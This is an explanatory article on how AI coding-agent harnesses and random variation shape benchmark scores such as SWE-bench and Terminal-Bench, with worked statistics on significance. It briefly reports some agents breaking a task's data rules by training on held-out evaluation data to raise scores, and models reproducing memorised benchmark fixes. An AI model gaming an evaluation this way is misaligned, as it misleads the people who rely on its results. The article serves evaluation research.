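# How harness details such as submission reminders and turn limits change the benchmark scores of AI coding agents

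## What is a harness, and how does a run become a score?

Companies and researchers use coding benchmarks, which are collections of programming tasks with automatic tests, to measure how well AI systems write software. The score usually appears beside the name of a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. But a language model can't open a file or run a test by itself. It needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), a program that runs commands for it, sends back the output, stops the run if it goes on too long and collects the finished work. A model together with its harness is an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model.

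A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Small harness details, such as a reminder to submit the work or a cap on the number of steps, sometimes change scores by tens of percentage points. Yet swapping one finished harness for another often changes them no more than repeating the same run would. Following a single run closely helps explain how both can be true.

### One task from start to grade

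An old bug report for Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, concerns `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, a function that checks logins. The function queries the database even when it has no username to look for. This report became the task django-11451 in SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers built this task, like the others. They took an issue that developers had already resolved and restored the code to its state before the fix. The model gets the issue text and the old code, but not the tests that came with the fix.

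A run begins when the harness starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the repository (the project's files) and the software it depends on. The harness then sends the model a first message with instructions, the issue text and a description of the tools. A tool is an action the harness carries out when the model requests it, most commonly running a shell command. Models process text as word fragments called tokens, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one call.

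Suppose the model replies with a request to search the repository for "authenticate". The harness runs the search in the container, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. A turn is one call to the model plus the execution of the action it chose. On the next turn the model might open `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, then edit it, then run some of Django's existing tests to check whether the edit broke anything. The run can continue after a malformed reply or a command that takes too long. The harness mini-SWE-agent, for example, adds the error message to the conversation and carries on, as Gulati describes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025).

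The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, and the cost of a run grows faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call reads 50,000, and all fifty together read about 1.3 million. A hundred calls read about 5 million. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research group's own test runs, describes the same quadratic growth. This growth is presumably a large part of why harnesses have limits.

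The agent makes its submission when it declares its work finished and hands it over. The benchmark grades a patch, which is a set of code changes. In mini-SWE-agent's setup for SWE-bench, which the evaluation toolkit EvalScope mirrors, the agent submits by printing a fixed marker line followed by the patch. The patch that Django's developers wrote for django-11451 adds two lines that return immediately if the username or password is missing.

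The grader applies the patch to the repository and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set, the regression tests, passed before the patch and must still pass. A single failure in either set fails the task. Regression tests are useful even for a fix this small. If the same two lines are placed slightly too early in the function, before it has looked for the username among its other arguments, the pointless query disappears, but a login that supplies the username under another label, such as "email", now fails. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a one-line hint about the task, the model reproduced the fix from memory but put the two lines in exactly that early position.

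The code that runs the hidden tests is often called a "harness" too. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent, from an agent harness, which wraps a model.

### The benchmarks and their present standing

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 Python tasks that human reviewers selected from the 2,294 in the original SWE-bench, and it became a standard entry in announcements of new models. It is now largely solved, with Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026 on Vals AI's archived *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. OpenAI dropped the benchmark that February, partly because every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. The solutions had leaked into training data. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often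 tests that accept only one implementation.

A score of 97% is surprising given those findings. OpenAI's percentage amounts to 82 tasks that it considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Memorization of the published fixes seems the most likely explanation, though newer models may also have become better at guessing what the tests require.

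Contamination probably distorts comparisons of harnesses less than comparisons of models, because every harness runs the same model, which has memorized the same material. Saturation is a bigger problem, because when a model already passes nearly every task, a better harness can barely raise the score.

The data company Scale AI intended SWE-Bench Pro to be a harder benchmark. It has 1,865 tasks according to Tessl, of which 731 are public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation.

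Terminal-Bench goes beyond bug fixing. Its agents work at a command line and may have to produce a database snapshot, a formal proof or a music score. A grader then checks the result in a separate container. Terminal-Bench 3.0 opened with 74 tasks in seven domains and a best score of 34.4%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and its makers still see a lot of room for better results. The 3.0 results list model and harness together, as in "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)". The makers treat a change to the agent's time, memory or processor allowance as a new major version that requires fresh runs.

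### What the harness decides

The SWE-bench team deliberately made mini-SWE-agent minimal. Its core loop is about 100 lines of Python, although the whole package is about 9,000 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The model's only tool is the bash shell, so it has to search, read and edit with ordinary shell commands. According to its documentation, each command runs independently of the last, so changing directory in one turn has no effect on the next. The SWE-bench team uses this harness to compare models, and Vals AI does the same, reasoning that a minimal harness leaves the work to the model.

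Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is close to the other extreme. Barbaste and colleagues examined a circulating snapshot of its source code and counted 43 tools, some of which load only on demand. They also found a permission system, plugins and sub-agents, which the main agent can start and hand work to. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. Anthropic offers the same loop as a kit for other programmers, and its *How the agent loop works* lists tools, permissions, cost limits and output among the things they can control. "Claude Code" in a table of results can therefore refer to more than one configuration.

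Large or small, a harness settles the following:

1. The instructions. Epoch AI's prompt includes the token budget and tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that warning a model might sensibly rename a method, update the tests to match, and then fail the hidden tests, which still use the old name.
2. The tools. Epoch AI gives the model a shell, a text editor and a tool for applying patches, where mini-SWE-agent gives only the shell.
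3. The memory of the conversation. mini-SWE-agent keeps every message and crashes if the conversation outgrows the context window, as Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found in its source code. Others drop old tool output or have a model summarise it.
4. The limits. These may count turns, money, time or tokens. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of fresh reading and writing per task, plus 20 million of text that the provider has already processed and stored.
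5. The stopping rule. mini-SWE-agent stops when a command's output begins with the marker line, or when it hits a limit. A variant in the open-source project OpenJarvis has no submit action, and the run ends at the first reply in which the model requests no tool.
6. The collection of the answer. mini-SWE-agent takes the patch that the agent printed. The OpenJarvis variant works out for itself which files have changed. Epoch AI takes the current state of the code when a limit cuts a run short, which not every harness does.

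Rombaut's study shows how much harness designs vary. It compares the source code of 13 open-source harnesses along 12 dimensions, from the shape of the main loop to what survives between sessions. Claude Code is missing because Anthropic had not published its source. Aider gives the model no tools and leaves the user to pick the files, while Moatless Tools defines 37 tools. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of stages, while Moatless Tools can explore alternative edits as a tree, much as a chess program explores moves. Seven of the 13 use the plain loop from the Django example as their main structure. Rombaut identifies five building blocks (the plain loop, generate-test-repair, plan-then-execute, repeated attempts and tree search), and 11 of the 13 harnesses combine more than one. The study also finds seven strategies for handling a conversation that grows too long.

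One oddity Rombaut found is that Agentless, in one of its modes, answers every edit with the same message saying the edit succeeded, whatever the model wrote. Still, every harness in the study that lets the model choose its next action gives it some way to read, search, edit and execute. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, arguing that scores mix the harness's design with the model's ability and incidental settings such as turn limits. The study therefore describes design choices but doesn't measure their effect on scores.

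A harness can also change while keeping its name. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted the model's command from its written reply, while version 2 uses the structured tool calls that model providers support. Version 1 also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero wherever it could, and version 2 doesn't set it. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its harness, containers and token limits at the same time. Key models scored significantly higher when retested, but the rise can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

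### From runs to a pass rate

A run can fail in two quite different ways. It may leave nothing to grade, because the agent never submitted, or because it submitted an empty patch (one with no code changes) or a patch that doesn't fit the repository. Or it may produce a proper patch that fails the tests. Let *N* be the number of runs, one per task, *G* the number that yield a gradable patch, and *P* the number whose patch passes. Then

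*P/N* = *G/N* × *P/G*

or, in words, the pass rate equals the share of runs with a gradable patch times the share of those patches that pass. This holds by arithmetic, whatever the agent does. (Evaluators do differ over *N*. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477.)

Here are three invented harnesses, all running the same model on the same 500 tasks:

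| Invented harness | Gradable patches | Passing patches | Share gradable | Share of those that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards unfinished work | 400 | 300 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Grades unfinished work | 480 | 320 | 96% | 66.7% | 64% |
| Discards unfinished work, better editing tool | 400 | 340 | 80% | 85% | 68% |

Grading unfinished work adds 80 patches, but only 20 of them pass, because they come from runs that were already going badly. This lowers the average quality of the patches but raises the pass rate by 4 percentage points. The model wrote exactly the same code in both cases, so the drop in average quality doesn't mean that the second harness hurt the model. With the better editing tool, the model does write different code, and the 8-point gain comes entirely through the second factor.

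The identity also limits how much a reminder to submit can raise the pass rate. A run can't pass without a patch, so the pass rate can't exceed the share of runs with a gradable patch. Claude Opus 5 passed 97.0% of its 500 runs, so at most 15 ended with nothing to grade, and getting all of those to submit could raise its pass rate by at most 3 points. Command A, last on the same leaderboard, passed 7.8%, or 39 tasks. Its other 461 runs either ended without a patch or produced one that failed, and the pass rate doesn't show how many did each.

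## How large must a difference be to rule out chance?

Suppose an evaluator changes one detail of a harness, runs 500 tasks again, and sees the pass rate rise from 60% to 64%. The change may have helped, but the pass rate would probably have moved without it, because a rerun of every task with the same model, harness and settings almost never gives exactly the same score. Before crediting the change with the 4 points, the evaluator needs to know how much the scores of two such reruns usually differ.

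### Why identical runs differ

Much of the variation comes from sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that serves the model draws one at random. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same request can produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The server's load can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens is more probable.

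Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

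A coding agent acts on what it has written and then reads the result, so a small difference in wording can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts at the same Django task, both at temperature zero, in which the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One attempt then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and passed.

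Scores may also vary because companies that host models can change the model's build, its load or the routing of requests at any time, and an evaluator can't hold these constant (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*). Technical faults end some attempts too. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a comparison of three harnesses on seven models, Liu and Han (2026) lost two of 45 attempts this way in one run. They excluded both and reported 19 passes out of 43, or 44.2%. Counting them as failures would have given 42.2%.

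### Ten reruns of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much pass rates vary across repeated runs of the same setup. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each model at the temperature its makers recommend and again at zero, which gave 12 setups. They ran each setup ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a setup's best and worst pass rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%.

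The spread over ten reruns is usually wider than the gap between two. The standard deviation, roughly the distance of a typical run from the average, had a median of 1.5 points across the setups. If pass rates follow a bell curve, which fits 11 of the 12 setups reasonably well, two reruns with that standard deviation differ by 1.7 points on average and by more than 4.2 points about one time in 20. So a 4-point rise from a single run of each version suggests a real improvement, but chance alone produces a rise that large fairly often.

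Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six combinations of model and harness, compared with the suggested temperature, and raised it in four. DeepSWE-preview's score also fell, from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) had advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the behaviour under study, as it did here for DeepSWE-preview.

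### Counting flips

Two harnesses that attempt the same tasks can be compared task by task, which is more informative than comparing two totals. Let *b* be the number of tasks that pass only under harness A, *c* the number that pass only under harness B, and *n* the number of tasks. Tasks that pass under both or fail under both cancel out, so the difference in pass rate is

(*b* − *c*)/*n*

The remaining *b* + *c* tasks are flips, tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. If neither harness has an advantage, each flip is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. In *m* tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of √*m*. The difference in pass rate therefore has a standard error (the standard deviation that chance alone would give it) of about

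√(*b* + *c*)/*n*

If two harnesses each pass about 80% of 445 tasks and disagree on 62 of them, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is √62/445, or 1.8 percentage points. An evaluator who knew only the two pass rates would have to treat them as independent samples and would get 2.7 points. The paired calculation, which compares the harnesses task by task, is more precise because a task that is hard under one harness is usually hard under the other. Miller recommends it wherever feasible because it improves precision without requiring more runs.

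With few flips, an exact calculation is safer. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the flips at least as unevenly as observed, in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

Suppose harnesses A and B get different results on only six tasks of a 45-task benchmark. If A solves all six, it leads by 6/45, or 13 points, and the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If A solves five and B solves one, the lead is 9 points and the p-value is 0.22. If they differ on only five tasks, the p-value is 0.06 even when A solves all five. So a 13-point lead on 45 tasks can be barely significant, and a 9-point lead may be due to chance.

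The standard-error formula would understate the uncertainty here. It gives √6/45, or 5.4 points, so a 13-point gap is almost two and a half standard errors from zero. On a bell curve, that corresponds to a p-value of 0.014, less than half the exact one. The position paper *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues more generally that methods relying on the bell curve usually understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks by a wide margin.

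### What a single run can detect

The number of flips, fixed at six so far, also varies by chance. Liu and Han accounted for this using their first round of runs, in which their harnesses disagreed on 14% of tasks. At that rate, 45 tasks would produce about six flips on average, but 38% of comparisons would have five or fewer, too few for any significant result. Even if one harness won every flip, the test would therefore detect the difference only 62% of the time. The usual target for this detection rate, called power, is 80%. A true difference of 12.9 points would be detected about half the time.

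On 445 tasks, the same 14% gives about 62 flips. A significant result now requires a split of 40 to 22 or one still more uneven, which is a lead of 18 tasks, or 4 points. But if the true difference is exactly 4 points, bad luck will push the observed gap below 4 about half the time. To reach significance in four comparisons out of five, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% power):

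2.8 × 1.8 points ≈ 5 points

Using the exact test, Liu and Han calculate that the smallest detectable difference is 5.2 points. This figure depends on how often runs disagree. For one model whose runs disagreed less, it was 3.7 points on the same tasks.

| Tasks | Flips expected at 14% | Smallest significant lead | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | about 6 | 13 points (6 to 0) | none |
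| 445 | about 62 | 4 points (40 to 22) | about 5 points |

Smaller differences require much more data to detect. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 2-point difference from one run of each harness would take more than 2,700 tasks, over five times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. The alternative is to run each harness several times on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs of each setup on the full benchmark, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

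Passing a significance test once is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses on the larger set of tasks. In the first run, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, with a p-value of 0.024 after correction for comparing several pairs. Someone who saw only the second run could reasonably have reported a harness effect, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

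Repeated runs of one task aren't independent evidence about tasks in general. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with three repeats on each of five tasks. The analysis averages each task's repeats, which leaves five pairs to compare instead of 15 observations per configuration. The average difference was 2.41 standard errors, short of the 2.78 required for such a small sample. The guide also warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results.

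### One task, many attempts

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated one task hundreds of times, whereas a normal benchmark runs many tasks a few times each. The agent gets a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and has to improve it. The score is the chance that the finished program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. They tested three harnesses, each with two models, and ran every combination 52 times.

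The average scores of the six combinations of harness and model differed by at most 0.0095. The standard deviation across attempts with a typical combination was 0.0107, so repeating an attempt typically changed the score more than switching combinations changed the average. When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model using three attempts each, the harness with the lower long-run average scored higher in 28 to 44% of all possible draws. Reliably detecting the differences they observed between harnesses would take roughly 39 to 113 attempts with each harness, depending on the model.

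These numbers don't apply to SWE-bench, where random variation between attempts partly averages out across hundreds of tasks. They are more relevant to a team that tries two coding products on one of its own tasks and buys the one that does better.

Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules, however, raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the whole spread between the six averages. This helps a customer who wants a good program, but it can make a comparison misleading, because a harness that gets three tries can look better than a rival that gets one for that reason alone. The top scores also needed checking, because ten of the 312 attempts, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation.

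### These tasks, other tasks, other models

A real difference between two harnesses on one benchmark can still be weak evidence of how they compare on other tasks. If harness A always passes six tasks that B always fails, and B always passes three that A always fails, A will lead by three tasks in every rerun. But a fair coin tossed nine times splits six to three or more unevenly about half the time, so the lead is almost no evidence about which harness would score higher on a new set of similar tasks.

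*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise that comes from answering the same tasks again and noise that comes from which tasks the benchmark contains. Rerunning the same tasks reduces only the first kind, while adding tasks reduces both. McNemar's test on a single run of each harness accounts for both kinds together but doesn't show how much each contributes.

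Whether reruns are worth paying for depends on how much of the standard error comes from the choice of tasks and how much from variation between repeated answers. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same version of a model. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the one due to repeated answers. Averaging results over five successive versions from each training run raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. The ratio is probably similar for two harnesses around one model, since mostly the same tasks are easy or hard for both, but it could be quite different if the harnesses have very different tools.

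Tasks may also be less independent than the formulas assume. Miller found that on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Many SWE-bench tasks share a repository, so a harness that suits Django could gain on a whole group of tasks. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond those repositories should treat the 5-point figure as a minimum.

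More reruns or tasks can't show whether a difference between harnesses holds for other models. In the averages that Bjarnason and colleagues report at the suggested temperatures, Qwen3-32B scores 7.5 points higher with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent. The gap is 3.0 points for DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model that its makers trained inside R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 scores 28.6 points lower with R2E-Gym, at 34.9% against 63.5%. Each comparison uses ten runs per harness over 500 tasks, so chance is not a plausible explanation for any of these differences. The two harnesses differ in many ways, including a limit of 500 tool calls in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym, and the study didn't test which of these caused Devstral-2's much lower score with R2E-Gym.

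## What happens when an agent stops without submitting?

Harnesses also differ in what they do when an agent stops without submitting. One agent may have run out of turns with a correct fix in the files. Another may have written "Now I'll edit the function" and ended its reply there. A harness can fail both runs, grade whatever changes it finds, or tell the agent to continue, and the same model can score differently under each rule.

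### The ways a run can end

| How the run ends | What the harness can do |
|---|---|
| The agent submits | Grade the patch, or ask the agent to review it first |
| The run reaches a limit on turns, time or cost | Discard the work, or grade it as it stands |
| The conversation outgrows the context window | Discard the work, grade it, or shorten the conversation and continue |
| A response reaches the output cap, the maximum length of one model response | End the run, or ask the model to continue |
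| The model replies in plain text and requests no action | Treat the reply as the end, or ask for an action |
| A command, the container or the connection to the model fails | Show the model the error and continue, end the run and grade it, or leave the run out of the results |

An event that ends the run in one harness may have little effect in another. For example, an overfull context window stops mini-SWE-agent, but Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history and continue. In the OpenJarvis variant, an agent normally finishes by replying in plain text. In the test harness from *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such a reply uses up a turn, and three in a row end the run.

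Liu and Han exclude only runs that failed because of infrastructure faults, because those runs provide no information about the agent. They score runs that hit a limit the same way as any other run.

### Grading the work as it stands

When a harness grades at the limit, it evaluates whatever changes exist when a limit stops the agent, even if the agent hasn't submitted them. Compared with discarding the work, this can raise the pass rate but not lower it, because a discarded run counts as a failure.

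Some unfinished runs contain a correct fix. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nine runs hit the time limit, and three of those passed. They also ran a DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's own command-line harness on the same tasks. Six runs ended with an error, three of them after the agent had produced a passing patch. In each case, counting only runs that ended normally would have removed three passes out of 45, or almost 7 percentage points, though these numbers are small.

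A much larger set of runs comes from SWE-Bench Pro. nilenso's *Reference Tables* cover two models on 730 tasks each, in the harness SWE-agent:

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted normally | 643 | 438 |
| Submitted, with an error or limit on record | 75 | 185 |
| Never submitted | 12 | 107 |
| Passed | 319 (43.7%) | 265 (36.3%) |

Of GPT-5's 107 unsubmitted runs, 53 ended with a general error. Another 24 ended when a command took too long, 13 when they reached the total time limit, 9 when the context window overflowed, and 7 with malformed replies. The remaining run has no recorded reason.

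If all 107 of these runs had passed, GPT-5 would have gained 14.7 points and reached 51.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have gained only 1.6 points, reaching 45.3%, so GPT-5 would have overtaken it. But this is the most that a better rule for these runs could add, and the true gain could be close to zero. If the 107 had passed as often as GPT-5's submitted runs did (42.5%), the gain would be about 6 points. The true gain is probably smaller than that, because runs on hard tasks are presumably more likely to break down.

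Another reason to expect a smaller gain is that SWE-agent already tries to submit the existing changes when an error or a limit ends a run. The harness, not the agent, therefore probably submitted the work in most of the 185 GPT-5 runs in the second row. For example, 63 of the 72 GPT-5 runs that exceeded the context window still produced a submission. Many of the 107 may have had no changes to submit, in which case grading at the limit would add nothing. However, letting agents continue after an error could gain more than the ceiling, since it could also improve some of the half-finished patches among the 185.

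About three-quarters of the 7.4-point gap between the models comes from how often they submitted, and the rest from the pass rate of the submitted patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted on 98.4% of tasks and passed 44.4% of those, while GPT-5 submitted on 85.3% and passed 42.5%. The tasks on which GPT-5 never submitted may have been the harder ones, so the similar pass rates don't show that the two models fix bugs about equally well.

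How often GPT-5 fails to submit varies between setups. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran the model 250 times in mini-SWE-agent, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it submitted every time. Both the harness and the tasks differed from those in the runs where it failed to submit, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

Results from other harnesses on the same tasks can give a tighter estimate of the points lost. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent lost 11 of the 45 hard tasks to an overfull context window, a loss of at most 24 points. A very long conversation is often a sign that a run was already failing, and Liu and Han found that Claude Code and OpenCode had also failed eight of the 11. Winning the other three would add 6.7 points. On their larger set of 447 tasks, mini-SWE-agent lost 18 runs this way, and winning the six that another harness had solved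 would add 1.3 points.

### Responses that hit the output cap

Grading an agent's work when it hits a limit doesn't help if the agent hasn't edited anything yet. This can easily happen at the output cap, because some models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act.

Liu and Han saw agents stop without submitting when they ran Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set. OpenCode capped each response at 32,000 tokens and didn't ask the model to continue after it hit the cap. In 34 of OpenCode's 447 runs, hitting the cap ended the run, and 33 of those runs failed. The agents in these 34 runs had taken a median of 11 turns, and 32 of them hadn't changed the repository.

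Claude Code hit its cap in even more runs, 52, but it sent the model a prompt to continue, and only one of those runs ended at the cap. The runs that hit the cap passed 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest. The problem never arose in mini-SWE-agent, because the model's longest response there was 13,000 tokens.

OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on these tasks, and 33 failed runs amount to about 7 points. This suggests that a missing "please continue" message explains almost the whole gap, but Liu and Han tested this in two ways and got less clear results.

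They first tested a higher cap on 73 tasks where an OpenCode run had ended at the cap, running each task twice with the old cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99, out of 146 runs with each cap. The higher cap did better on 18 tasks and worse on eight, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.076).

Then they kept the old cap and gave OpenCode the exact continuation prompt that Claude Code uses. The modified harness sent it whenever the cap had cut off the last response or the agent had not changed the repository. They took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed in one of these ways and ran both the modified and unmodified versions twice on each. The pass rate was 58.5% without the prompt and 63.4% with it, or about 48 and 52 passes out of 82 (p = 0.29). The prompt also increased the number of turns by 23% and the input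 tokens by 30%.

OpenCode had failed every one of these tasks in the first run, yet it passed 58.5% of the time when Liu and Han ran it again with nothing changed. Anyone who reruns only the failures will see an improvement, whatever they changed in the meantime, so Liu and Han needed the unmodified runs for comparison.

The prompt appeared to do so little because whether a response hits the cap varies a lot from run to run. Responses hit the cap in 33 of the 41 original runs, but the prompt fired in only about 12 of the 82 new runs (15%). Four extra passes from those 12 opportunities are not evidence that the prompt doesn't work. A better test would save the state of a run when a response hits the cap, then continue one copy and end the other.

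If the 34 runs would otherwise have passed 58.5% of the time, OpenCode lost roughly 19 passes, or 4 points, to the cuts. Another calculation by Liu and Han gives a similar figure. When they left out every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost its run to a fault, OpenCode's deficit fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. So the output cap probably accounts for about half of the deficit, though neither calculation is a controlled experiment.

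### Work that the grader can't read

An agent can also finish its work and still fail because it delivers the work in the wrong form. The most extreme numbers come from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, on 350 bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages. With the model GLM 5.1, OpenClaw passed 19.1% of the tasks when minimal adapter code connected it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full adapter. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap of 54 points on 350 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

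The minimal adapter opened the task's container, sent OpenClaw the issue text and blocked network searches that could have revealed the fix. It then asked the model to write out the patch as text in its final reply. This kind of patch, a unified diff, gives the line numbers for each edited passage, the number of lines before and after the edit, and some unchanged lines around it, all of which must match the file. A miscounted line or a missing line break at the end can make the whole patch unusable, even if the new code is right. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches.

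With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly, and the benchmark's own program then computed the patch by comparing the repository with its original state. Fewer than 1.5% of the patches failed to apply. The full adapter also made several other changes:

- It reset the repository to the right starting version and removed later versions from its history, where an agent could have found the real fix.
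- It sent a standard prompt that told the agent where to work and asked it not to modify the tests or commit its changes.
- It removed stray files, such as the harness's own session records, from the patch.
- It collected the patch even if the harness had timed out or returned an error, which is grading at the limit.

Zheng and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these, but the effect of having more usable patches can be estimated. Under the minimal adapter, about 108 patches applied, and 67 of them, or 62%, passed. If nearly all 350 patches had applied and passed at that rate, the score would have been about 61%. More usable patches alone could therefore account for about 42 of the 54 points gained. This estimate is rough because small patches are probably both easier to write out by hand and more likely to be correct.

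Removing later versions can't explain the gain, because it lowered the scores of nine models by 0.6 to 8.0 points on the 300 tasks where Zheng and colleagues tested it.

So the 19.1% mostly measures whether GLM 5.1 can write a valid patch from memory. This skill is rarely needed, because even an agent that has to print its patch can normally use the version-control program git to generate it from the edited files.

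A data-analysis study shows the same problem with numerical answers. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) gave 153 statistical questions to LAMBDA, a system that writes and runs analysis code. LAMBDA was built for conversation and ends each turn with suggestions for next steps. In one case it correctly computed 4.4, then added a numbered list of suggestions, and the grading program couldn't identify which number was the answer.

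Whenever the program found no number, or more than three candidates, it sent a nudge, up to twice per question: "state a single numerical answer; respond with ONLY the number". Ninety-eight questions triggered a nudge, and 94 of them then yielded an answer that the program could grade. Across all 153 questions, the number of answers that the more lenient of two graders accepted as correct rose from 25 to 70.

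Zheng and Hsu favour the view that the nudge revealed answers LAMBDA already had, rather than making it do more work. Repeating the original question in the nudge brought no benefit, which suggests that LAMBDA only needed to know the format. But LAMBDA may have computed some of its answers only after the nudge, which sent it back into the loop where it could run more code. In 78 of the 94 cases, their grader had found no answer at all in the earlier output. In the other 16, it had found eight correct answers and eight wrong ones.

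### Submitting the wrong thing

A high submission rate (the share of runs in which the agent submits a patch that isn't empty) doesn't imply a high pass rate. Mehta ran four models in mini-SWE-agent, five times on each of 50 tasks, with up to 250 turns per run:

| Model | Submission rate | Pass rate | Share of submitted patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 67% |
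| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but more than half of its patches failed. On 19 of the 50 tasks, none of its five patches passed. A reminder to submit can't help on these tasks because GPT-5 already submitted every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted least often but passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5, although the uncertainty ranges of their pass rates overlap.

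Most of the repeated failures came from misreading the task rather than from careless mistakes. In one issue, Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, silently converts a certain kind of array when a user adds it to a table. The right fix removes the conversion, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each kept it and added a warning about it in all five of their runs.

Mehta tried to prevent such errors by prompting the model before its first edit. When asked to explain the bug and its plan, GPT-5 scored 46.0%, up from 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.8%, down from 65.2%. When asked to write a failing test first, GPT-5 scored 44.0%, and its average run grew from 10.5 turns to 17.2. With only 50 tasks, these results can't rule out an effect of a few points, but they show no sign of a large one.

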